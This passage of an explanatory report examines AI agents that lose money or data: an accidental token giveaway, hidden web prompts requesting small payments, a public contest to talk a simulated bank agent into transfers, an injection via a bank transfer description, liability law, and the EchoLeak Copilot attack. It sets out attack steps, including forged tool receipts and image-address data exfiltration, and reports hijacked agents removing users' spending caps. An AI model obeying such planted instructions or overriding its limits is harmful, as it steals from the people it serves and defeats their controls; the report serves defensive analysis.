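Hua and colleagues therefore propose a form of insurance. The company that provides an agent would publish rules, such as a maximum payment, and deposit money in advance. If the agent's records showed it had broken a rule, the user would receive a fixed sum from the deposit. This compensates the victim without reversing the payment, but the agent must record its payments in a form that software can check, and the deposit must be large enough.

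### Lobstar Wilde: a similar loss without a hijack

In February 2026 another agent gave away tokens worth even more, apparently by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency Solana to grow to $1 million. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motives instead of telling it what not to do. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and assigned 5 percent of the supply to its wallet. The agent began sending small amounts to people who asked for help.

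One of them asked on X for four Solana coins, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. Lobstar Wilde tried to send about that much in its own token but instead sent its entire holding, more than 50 million units. Pash put the loss at about $450,000.

Pash later traced the error to a crash. The agent had notes stored on disk, but the crash kept it from saving details from the current conversation, including that it already owned a large number of tokens. After a restart, it bought a small amount to give away, then checked its balance and found about 52 million tokens. It treated the full balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

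The request may have been a lie, but the stranger had asked for only $320, and no report describes a hijack. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, since the token attracted far more attention afterwards. If Pash's account is right, even a model that resisted every injection could have made this payment. A $500 limit would have blocked the payment and still allowed the $320 gift. A list of approved recipients would also have blocked the payment, but it would have prevented the agent from giving money to strangers, which was part of what the agent did.

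The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. Losses in small tokens are usually stated as the number of tokens times the latest price, which can be far more than a thief could collect. The figures for the DRB transfer may also be inflated in this way.

Wang and colleagues simulated this transfer too. GPT-5.6-luna never overpaid in 60 repeated sessions, and again only the small Llama model reproduced the loss. But the researchers list a token amount in the wrong unit among the hazards behind such accidents. Pash described a slightly different mistake, so the simulation may not have recreated the original conditions.

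Their wider catalogue suggests Lobstar Wilde is the more typical case. Of 72 incidents in which agents caused harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of 89 attacks researchers had demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections. The catalogue covers only public reports, and an owner is more likely to notice a deleted database or an empty wallet than a quiet theft of data.

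### Web pages that ask agents for small payments

Other attackers have tried for much smaller sums. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported injections on live web pages by March 2026, in *Fooling AI Agents*. Around the start of July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a fake software documentation site that its makers had pushed up in search results. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as a normal step in fixing an error. The site accepted cards and also asked for about 0.0012 ether, Ethereum's currency. An account on the code-sharing site GitHub had ten repositories linked to similar websites.

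ThreatLabz, Zscaler's research team, documents no victim. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they may have come from earlier schemes. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim. Some agents may have paid by card without anyone outside knowing, because card payments don't appear on a public ledger. The site also showed the fee to human visitors, so even a payment of exactly $3 would not prove that an agent had made it.

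ThreatLabz built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed test environment. Four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models. The result is a share of models tested, so it doesn't show how often agents in normal use would be tricked by the page.

The DRB transfer was worth as much as 58,000 payments of $3. That is a lot of payments for one fake documentation page, but 58,000 is less than 1 percent of the number of people who had set up Meta's Muse by October. A page is easy to copy, and each victim has little reason to investigate a $3 charge.

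SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects the attackers chose small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A limit of $500 a day would have prevented almost the entire loss from Grok's wallet, but it would allow 166 of these payments a day. Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction. A list of approved sellers would also stop the payments, but it would prevent an agent from buying from any shop its user hasn't used before.

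## A public contest to rob a test bank

A spending limit or a list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet. In 2026, APort Technologies, a Toronto company that makes authorization checks for AI agents, tested such limits on a much larger scale in a public contest. It put payment agents in charge of a simulated bank and invited anyone to talk them into sending money, with prizes totaling $6,500.

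Uchi Uchibeke, the founder of APort, ran the contest from March to August, though nearly 98 percent of the attacks arrived in the first week. After removing empty entries and seven that contained personal information, Uchibeke had 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the results of replaying them on 14 models from eight labs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one set of runs, every transfer the model requested went through, while in the other, APort's authorization check examined each transfer first. Some runs used only the attacker's last message, and others used the whole series of messages.

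The participants wrote to the agent directly, as a bank's customers would, so the contest did not test indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025 through emails, files and web pages. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent on the most resistant model to 8.5 percent on the least. An attack usually counted only if the agent's final reply also didn't reveal the harm, so these rates can't be compared with Uchibeke's. The bank contest is closer to the situation of a company whose customer-service agent can pay refunds.

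### How the check decides

APort's check follows a specification called the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out in detail. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. When the model's output requests a payment, the software holds the request and works through a fixed series of tests:

1. Is the passport active?
2. Does it include permission to make payments?
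3. Are there rules for this kind of payment, and has the passport's holder passed the identity checks that they require?
4. Does the payment break any of the rules, for example on the amount or the recipient?

A payment that fails any test doesn't run. The check also blocks a payment when it can't reach a decision, for instance because the rules are missing. It doesn't use a language model, so the same payment and passport always give the same result. The median check takes 53 milliseconds. The check doesn't use the conversation either, so a participant's story about a relative in hospital can't affect the result.

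All this works only if the surrounding software calls the check before every payment. Bankr had a simpler safeguard of this kind but lost it when its developers rewrote the agent.

### Why only three of the five levels count

The contest had five levels, each with its own passport. Uchibeke's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* gives the amounts in the vaults.

| Level | Permitted recipients | Cap per payment | Money in the vault |
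|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | Three approved addresses | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 3 | One approved address | $500 | $50,000 |
| 4 | One approved address, with an audit code | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | Nobody | No payments | $1,000,000 |

At Level 1 the passport allowed payments to anyone, so no recipient was forbidden. At Level 5 it allowed no payments at all, and the agent's instructions told the model to call the transfer tool anyway because a guard would intercept the call. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs at this level paid out, more than two-thirds of them to the bank's own addresses. With the check, none of 20,109 runs did. This result confirms that the check was working, but it would have been the same regardless of how good the attacks were.

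Uchibeke's first paper, from March, relied on a comparison of these two levels: a 74.6 percent success rate at Level 1 and no successes in 879 attempts at Level 5. The comparison is weak because one policy permitted what the other prohibited, and because participants chose which level to attack.

Some participants objected at the time. On CTFtime (2026), a site that lists security contests, one asked the organizers to disclose whether Level 5 could be won. Uchibeke replied that a winner would have to bypass the check, and in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions* called the level "unwinnable by design". Level 5 carried $5,000 of the prize money, compared with $1,500 for Levels 3 and 4 combined and nothing for Level 2.

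Levels 2 to 4 allow payments to some recipients and forbid them to others, so a check can fail either by letting a forbidden payment through or by blocking every payment.

### Forbidden transfers with and without the check

With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 runs at Levels 2 to 4 (0.182 percent) sent money to a recipient the policy did not allow. With the check, none of 69,297 runs did. The totals differ because some planned runs are missing, most of them runs with the check. In the 68,970 pairs where the same model received the same attack in the same form with and without the check, there were 105 forbidden transfers without it and none with it.

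A test can put an upper bound on the true success rate, though it can't prove that the rate is zero. The runs with the check came from 790 sessions. If a fraction *p* of all such sessions would beat the check, the chance of seeing no successes in 790 sessions is (1 − *p*)^790. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/790, or 0.38 percent, so a higher true rate would make Uchibeke's result quite unlikely.

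Uchibeke counted sessions rather than runs because one person's attacks resemble each other, and replaying them on 14 models does not make them independent. The 0.38 percent is a share of sessions, so it shouldn't be compared with the 0.182 percent, which is a share of runs. With the model alone, 24 of the 790 sessions (3.0 percent) produced at least one forbidden transfer. The check reduced that rate to somewhere between zero and 0.38 percent.

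The bound holds only for attackers like these. About 69 percent of the attacks were false claims of authority or plain requests for a transfer, aimed at the model. A check made of ordinary code could contain a mistake that thousands of attempts to persuade the model might never trigger. Attacks adapted to the check, like those Wang and colleagues tried, would be a harder test.

Replaying old messages also favours the model. In the live contest, 18 percent of Level 3 attempts ended in a payment, but in the replay the models requested one in only 0.1 percent of Level 3 runs. The live agents ran on Claude models, so the choice of model may explain some of the gap. But a live participant can also read the agent's answer and try something else, while replayed messages stay the same whatever the new model says. A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 0.182 percent of the time.

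Uchibeke designed the contest, ran the test and analysed the results, and Uchibeke's company makes the product that came out well. The main count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a program took it from the transfers that ran. Uchibeke has published the runs and the scoring code, so others can repeat the count, but this doesn't settle whether another design would have been a harder test of the check. Two language models also judged every run as a cross-check, and one of them missed more than a third of the confirmed successes. Uchibeke had also promised a human review of about 300 runs but did not finish it.

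### Two sessions produced half of the thefts

A single session accounts for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers. Two sessions produced half of them and ten produced 90 percent.

One trick accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden transfers. In 103 attacks, all at Level 2, the participant's message contained a forged receipt suggesting that the bank's own verification tool had already approved the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, the trick worked in 111 of 1,441 runs, or 7.7 percent. The rate for the rest of the collection, which had no forged receipts, was 0.037 percent.

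The average of 0.182 percent mainly reflects how many participants thought of the forged receipt. Someone who already knows the trick has a chance closer to 7.7 percent and can try again. The models failed here because they could not reliably tell the customer's text from a tool's output. CaMeL tries to restore that boundary by recording where each piece of data came from. APort's check needed no such record because it compared the actual recipient with the list and found that the recipient was not on it.

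The forged receipts worked on seven of the 14 models, and five models sent no forbidden transfers at these levels. In Uchibeke's data, successful attacks rarely carried over from one model to another. Of the 73 full conversations that fooled any model, 61 fooled only one or two, and none fooled more than five. This gives some support to a company that wants to choose one of the five models and do without a check, but it also makes a clean record against this collection poor evidence of how a model would handle a new attack. GPT-6 Astra's record also partly reflects its provider's filter, which rejected 538 of the runs across all levels before the model saw the message. Uchibeke counted these as runs without a transfer.

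### How much a cap can save

Suppose that a bank enforces a cap on each payment but has no recipient list. At the average rate of 0.182 percent, 1,000 attacks would lead to about 1.8 forbidden transfers. If each is a single payment at the maximum, the expected loss is:

- 1,000 × 0.00182 × $2,500 = about $4,550 with Level 2's cap
- 1,000 × 0.00182 × $500 = about $910 with Level 3's cap

Level 1's cap would save nothing, because $50,000 was five times what the vault held.

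However, a hijacked agent may pay more than once. Ten payments of $2,500 would empty the Level 2 vault, and 100 payments of $500 would empty the Level 3 vault. A daily cap limits the total. The sample passport in Uchibeke's March paper allows $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. If nobody notices a hijack for three days, the loss can't exceed $75,000, whatever the attacker persuades the model to do.

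The check can enforce a daily cap only if it adds up earlier payments. Uchibeke acknowledged in March that the published version checked each request separately, so a series of small permitted payments could together exceed a limit. A draft of the next version keeps running totals.

The agent must also be unable to change or remove the cap. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, hijacked agents running on nine of ten leading models removed spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). In the insurance scheme that Hua and colleagues propose, the cap is part of a registered promise, and changing the cap requires registering a new promise.

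### Payments that the policy permits

The check achieved its zero while refusing less than 1% of transfer requests. It examined 25,640 requests and refused 187, of which 148 named a forbidden recipient. With the check in place, 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4 still made a payment.

Nearly 98 percent of the runs that ended in a payment were at Level 4, where the agent's instructions were to pay the approved recipient when a request included the right details. The agent was therefore often following the bank's instructions when it paid, even though the requests came from people trying to rob the bank. Uchibeke did not try to determine which payments were legitimate, and the check could not be used to tell either.

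In the live contest, participants won 87.2 percent of their attempts at Level 4 with the check switched on. They had learned from the agent who the approved recipient was and what an audit code looked like, and then made requests that satisfied every rule. Uchibeke concludes that the defence worked but that attackers could satisfy the policy. That is a fair description of the software, but it would do little to reassure a bank. A code issued for a single payment by someone outside the conversation would have been much harder to obtain.

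In the contest, the approved recipients belonged to the bank, so participants gained only the prize from a permitted payment. Outside the contest, an approved recipient may be a supplier who overcharges or an account that the attacker controls. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked for a second payment for the same data, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. One of these payments was a tenth of a cent, which no sensible spending cap would block. A recipient list wouldn't block it either, because the seller would have to be on the list for the agent to buy anything from it. Comparing each request with the agent's receipts would catch the repeat charge. Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5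 paid all nine.

A hijacked agent can also pay a genuine shop for the wrong goods. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested agents that use AP2, a protocol for purchases by AI agents. Text in a product description could make an agent fill a cart with something other than what the user had been shown, and the cart still passed all the protocol's checks. This attack succeeded 56 percent of the time on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The researchers propose a stricter check that ties each item in the cart to the listing the user saw.

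Another gap is that the Open Agent Passport identifies the agent but not the person behind each message, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out. If the owner and a stranger can both write to the same agent, the check applies the same rules to both. *aiAuthZ* adds proof of the sender's identity to every message.

Uchibeke's test also included no honest customers, so it can't show how often the check would refuse a payment that it should allow.

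### A small wallet trial with hidden instructions

The cryptocurrency trial in *Proof-Gated Signing* is much smaller, but it did use indirect injection. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model faced twelve attacks between them, and the models themselves resisted eight. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange, and did not pay a bogus fee. Opus also declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying to comply with those two, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the calls.

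The remaining attack was a deposit to a fake service, which both models proposed. The trial's guard refused both deposits because money would have left the wallet with nothing coming back. Twelve attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but it makes sense that this one got past the models. A deposit to a fake service looks just like a deposit to a real one, so a well-trained model had little to recognize in the request itself.

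The guard would also refuse a real service of the same type until the wallet's owner added it to a list, so its protection depends on how carefully the owner checks new entries. In a larger set of scripted tests, a plain list alone stopped about 71 percent of harmful transactions but blocked 20 of 120 harmless ones, mostly because an honest exchange wasn't on it. The full guard stopped 131 of 140 harmful transactions and blocked only three harmless ones. The same person wrote the guard and the tests, so these figures may overstate how well it works.

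The guard did better partly because it accounts for changes between the check and the payment. On a blockchain, the owner of a token can raise its transfer fee in that interval, so a payment that looked fine when the guard approved it can deliver far less to the recipient. The guard attaches conditions to each transaction, such as the minimum amount the recipient must receive, and the wallet cancels the transaction if they are not met. In 50 scripted tests with such changes, the plain list missed 40 and the full guard missed none.

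All nine harmful cases that the guard failed to stop involved a slow drain. The attacker's exchange took about 1.8 percent of each trade, less than the 3 percent that the policy tolerated, and the agent traded there repeatedly. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the attacker's gain below $4,800, compared with as much as $10,800 without a guard. But ordinary fees count toward the same budget. Across five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, the budget ran short in three sessions, so the guard refused nine of the transactions.

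## AI agents in ordinary bank accounts and who bears the loss

In April 2026 the security company Blue41 described a test in which a two-cent bank transfer turned a bank's AI assistant into a channel for phishing (imitating a trusted organization to get someone's login details). The assistant belonged to bunq, a European online bank with more than 20 million customers, whereas Uchibeke's contest used a simulated bank.

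*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how testers sent €0.02 to an account and put an injection in the transfer's description, a short text that any sender can write. When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with the other records and showed the holder what looked like a genuine request from the bank to confirm their identity again.

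A phishing email has to imitate a bank, and many people have learned to distrust such emails. This message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

The testers relied on two of the assistant's abilities, reading account data and writing to the customer. They did not show it moving money. To steal money, an attacker would have needed the customer to respond to the message, and would then have needed to use the stolen details. Vissers and Van hamme point out that an assistant that can only read can still mislead people, and that the risk grows when it can also operate the account.

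bunq already had filters against injections. They could catch a crude one, but a more careful one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data. Blue41 and bunq discussed several repairs, including restricting the links in the assistant's answers and keeping descriptions away from the model when a question doesn't require them. Text that never reaches the model can't hijack it, but a customer who asks what a payment was for needs the assistant to read the description.

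According to Vissers and Van hamme, bunq's repairs fixed the flaw. Blue41 worked with bunq on the problem and published the account as a case study of its own services, so it had reasons to make the danger look serious and the repair look effective. A single controlled demonstration also doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

### Outside agents in American accounts

In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that large US banks were finding AI agents they had not supplied operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. But Mills's sources also said some agents had contacted call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

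An agent that logs in and pays the electricity bill as requested breaks the bank's rules but does no harm. If it misreads the request and pays the bill twice, it has made an error, as Lobstar Wilde apparently did with its tokens. If it pays a criminal because of instructions hidden in an email, it has been hijacked. Mills's report doesn't establish that any of the agents were hijacked, gives no number of accounts, and mentions no customer who lost money. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms."

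Banks can't easily sort these cases. They see a valid login and a payment order, but not the user's request or the text that the agent read. An action that looks independent to a bank may follow from a broad instruction, such as telling an agent to take care of the bills. The company that runs the agent may have a record of the request and the text, but the bank usually doesn't.

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from Ward's own. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that an agent may use the customer's login, phone and internet address. ING Direct's login cookies had a similar weakness in 2008.

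Several banks responded by restricting agents' access. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only information with certain providers, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it works out who is liable for payments they authorize, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents.

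These banks also have a commercial motive for objecting to agents. Albu reports that US lenders told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That might benefit customers at the bank's expense, so a bank's objection to an agent isn't always evidence that the agent endangers customers.

### When a transfer counts as unauthorized

If an agent sends money to a criminal from a US consumer's account, the division of the loss depends mainly on Regulation E, the federal rule that carries out the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It does not cover business accounts. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if it meets three conditions:

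1. Someone other than the customer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The customer received no benefit from it.

An exception applies to people to whom the customer gave an access device, meaning a card, a code or another way into the account. Their transfers count as authorized even if they exceed what the customer allowed. If someone lends a cousin a debit card to buy groceries and the cousin buys a television, the cardholder bears the whole cost. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers, and it doesn't cover anyone who got the device from the customer through fraud or robbery.

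A login can be an access device. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) includes a username and password in its definition of the term. An American customer who gave up a password in response to a phishing message like the one at bunq would probably be protected by Regulation E, because the thief obtained the password by fraud. A customer who willingly gave the password to an assistant that a criminal later hijacked is in a weaker position.

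The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, raised this problem in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), after a symposium on the subject. It asked whether a customer who lets an agent use an account has given away an access device, and what follows if someone compromises the agent. The association said that how the exception applies to AI agents is "unclear, at best."

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, so someone else must have initiated the hijacked transfer. If the customer initiated it, using the agent as a tool, the transfer was authorized. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, the exception may apply, because the customer gave that company the login. If the attacker initiated it, the transfer was unauthorized, because the customer did not give the attacker the login.

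The association's paper mentions a Connecticut credit card case from 2001 that favors the banks. A cardholder who received $25 a month for letting another person use the account could not dispute charges, even though a third person might have made them. But the ruling depended on the monthly payment, which counted as a benefit, and someone whose hijacked assistant pays a criminal gets no benefit from the transfer.

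### A $2,000 transfer under each reading

Suppose an assistant with a customer's login reads a hostile email on Monday and sends $2,000 to a criminal. The customer notices that day and calls the bank on Tuesday. The table shows how the loss would be divided if nobody recovered the money, both in this case and if the customer reported late.

| Legal reading | Customer pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|
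| Authorized: the customer initiated the transfer or gave access to whoever did | $2,000 | $0 |
| Unauthorized, and the login counts as stolen | $50 | $1,950 |
| Unauthorized, and the login counts as stolen, but half the money leaves on Friday and the customer calls the next week | $500 | $1,500 |
| Unauthorized, with no lost or stolen login | $0 | $2,000 |

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, written by Benton (2025) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains the limits on what customers pay. A customer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50. A customer who reports later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the transfer, pays at most $500.

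A customer who reports late still pays no more than $50 in total for transfers made before the end of the two business days. If the whole $2,000 left on Monday, the customer would owe $50, not $500, even after waiting two weeks to call.

The higher limit matters when more money leaves after the two days. In the variation, the agent sends $1,000 on Monday and $1,000 on Friday. The customer's share would be $50 + $1,000 = $1,050, but the limit caps it at $500. The bank must also show that a prompt call would have prevented Friday's transfer.

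After the 60 days, the customer has unlimited liability for further transfers that a report would have prevented. This could be expensive for someone whose agent repeats a small payment every month, since few people check every line of a statement.

The attacker used the agent's access but never held the login, so the customer can argue that no access device was lost or stolen and that they owe nothing. Benton reproduces a table used by bank examiners, which lists no liability for transfers made without a lost or stolen device if the customer reports them within the 60 days. A bank might answer that the agent still used an access device, and that the $50 and $500 limits should apply.

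The customer would be better protected against classic web injection than against a hijacked agent. If a hostile web page had taken the $2,000 through the flaw at ING Direct, the exception would not apply, because the customer would not have given anyone the login. The same theft through an agent can leave the customer with a much larger share of the loss, because the customer gave the agent access.

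A customer's protection also depends on the method of payment. Federal law limits liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, though it also makes an exception for people with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The major card networks promise customers no liability for unauthorized charges. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose newer payment systems, including cryptocurrency-based ones, because they are cheaper. Those systems may offer no such protection, and a blockchain transfer is also hard to reverse, as in the case of Grok's tokens.

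### The banks' new terms

In November 2026, several banks adopted terms that support the reading that the customer bears the entire loss. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarizes changes that took effect on November 24. Under the new terms, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you," and the customer is responsible for managing the tool's access. The bank can also block such tools.

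The agreement's wording appears firmer than the summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a clause under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you." If that clause were decisive, a transfer by a hijacked agent would fail the first condition for an unauthorized transfer, whatever the attacker had done.

Citi's new terms make customers who give an outside agent access responsible for everything it does, even if someone hacks it, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, PNC, Citizens and Bank of America have made similar changes. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* define an AI agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, which could cover much simpler programs than a language model with tools.

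The banks had applied the same principle to people for years. Wells Fargo's May agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had authorized, including transactions the customer did not want, "unless prohibited by applicable law." An earlier version of Citibank's *Terms & Conditions* treated any access with valid codes as authorized, no matter who used them.

The banks have a reasonable argument for this. They did not choose the agent or test it, and they can't see why it made a payment. If they had to refund every hijacked transfer, they would in effect insure technology companies' products, including ones the banks had told customers not to use. They would also have trouble telling a real hijack from a payment the customer had ordered and later regretted.

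But industry representatives have described the legal question as open. In June a member of Congress asked about payments that go wrong because an agent did something unauthorized. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, replied that regulators and Congress should consider what happens in that situation, according to a transcript in Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Bank Policy Institute* (2026). Five months later, banks were answering the question in their terms and conditions.

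### The case for customers

Benton explains that a bank's contract cannot make customers pay more for unauthorized transfers than Regulation E allows, and that customers cannot sign away their rights under the 1978 law. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits either. A customer who writes a PIN on a debit card is still protected if a thief uses it, so it would be odd for a bank to argue that a customer who trusted a well-known assistant was too careless to be protected.

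The bank also has to prove that a transfer was authorized. Its records will show a valid login, but a hijacked agent can use a valid login too. If the agent's records show that the customer asked for a summary of their email and that the instruction to pay came from a stranger's message, the customer has a strong argument that the attacker initiated the transfer. The bank can still reply that the customer gave the agent the login, so even good records may not decide the case.

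Two US consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, attended the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium. The association kept most comments anonymous, so its paper doesn't show either group's position on hijacked agents. The association does report that the consumer advocates supported rules based on principles that don't depend on a particular technology. The National Consumer Law Center has long urged Congress to extend the 1978 law to payments that criminals trick customers into making. If the law covered those payments, it would make little sense to exclude payments that criminals trick a customer's agent into making.

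Advocates can also point to the law's purpose. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the limits on liability with giving people enough confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments. Placing the loss on banks would give them a reason to build better safeguards, and banks can add a payment limit or a delay for thousands of customers at once. A customer can choose a different assistant but can't test how well it resists prompt injection.

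However, the bank doesn't control the model, and neither reading of Regulation E makes the agent's developer pay. A customer could sue the developer over a defective product, but participants in the symposium doubted that many people would sue over small losses. Legal costs are high, and most online services' terms require arbitration, which also prevents customers from suing as a group. Wells Fargo's agreement has similar restrictions, so courts may take years to give a clear answer.

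State authorities may act sooner. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Meanwhile, even unenforceable terms can affect customers, because someone who reads that an agent's payments are "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund.

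### How British law differs

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but it can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss. A customer who was grossly negligent in protecting the login may have to bear the whole loss, which Regulation E would not allow.

For a hijacked transfer of £2,000, a British customer might therefore lose nothing, £35 or the full amount. The dispute would be over whether the customer had consented to the payment and, if not, whether giving a password to an AI agent was grossly negligent, which requires much more than ordinary carelessness. American law has no such test, but a customer who willingly gave someone access can lose protection for that reason alone.

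Britain also has a separate scheme for scams. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. American law has no equivalent general rule. The British scheme was designed for cases where a person is tricked, and it is uncertain whether it would cover a payment made by a hijacked AI agent.

British banks generally have to ask for a second proof of identity, such as approval on a phone, when a customer makes an online payment. If a bank fails to ask when the rules require it, the customer usually doesn't have to pay for an unauthorised transfer. This gives banks a reason to keep a person involved. A hijacked agent with only a password could prepare the £2,000 transfer, but the customer would see a request to approve it. This protection fails if the agent can also approve requests on the phone,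 or if the customer approves them without reading them.

### Access that limits the loss

Mills reports that most US banks allow read-only access for agents or are moving toward it. A hijacked agent with read-only access could not send the $2,000 itself, but it could still reveal the customer's balance. The bank has to enforce the restriction, because a password normally gives an agent all the customer's rights.

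Robinhood, a US brokerage, lets agents trade and spend. Its agent accounts keep the money separate from the customer's other funds, let the customer set firm spending limits, and include a button that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker. Robinhood's terms make the customer accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent."

The separate account would help even if a court enforced that term. If the customer had put $300 into it and the agent could not borrow or transfer more, the theft would have been at most $300 instead of $2,000. The shut-off button is less dependable because the customer has to notice the hijack before the money is gone.

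## Email and databases: reading and sending with the user's rights

Read-only access protects the money in a bank account, but in office email and company databases the information itself is often what an attacker wants. Most published cases of this kind are demonstrations by security researchers on accounts they had set up themselves. In the one large theft, which began at the sales software company Salesloft in August 2025, the thieves used stolen tokens instead of an injection.

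### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee has permission to open and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data. An email can therefore reach the model before anyone has opened it.

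Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack on Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, later made it public. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it in four steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
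3. Following instructions in the email, Copilot puts sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image, and this request delivers the details to the outsider's server.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, but the app that displayed its answers could contact other servers, so stolen text could still be sent out. Someone who estimated the worst case from a list of Copilot's tools, as David C advises, could have missed this risk unless the list also included the app.

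Microsoft already had a filter for injections, another that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that let the app load images only from approved sites. The researchers got past all three, using an approved Microsoft service to get around the image rule. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They agreed that an attacker needed no login and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be severe. They disagreed mainly about scope, which is whether the flaw let an attacker harm something beyond the component that contained it. Microsoft said it did. If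 NIST had agreed, its score would have been 8.6. The rest of the gap comes from Microsoft's view that an attacker could also tamper with some data.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on June 11. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded "Exploitation: none." Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, and companies were using the product it targeted, but it was a demonstration with no known victims. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products, but in those the user had to click a link before any data left.

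Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text so that the model treats it as data, though David C's objection to labels applies here too. They also propose access rules based on where each passage came from, an idea similar to the records CaMeL attaches to data. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included an option to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. That would stop the malicious email from reaching Copilot, but Copilot could then not answer questions about a customer's latest message.

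### A calendar invitation and the Comet browser

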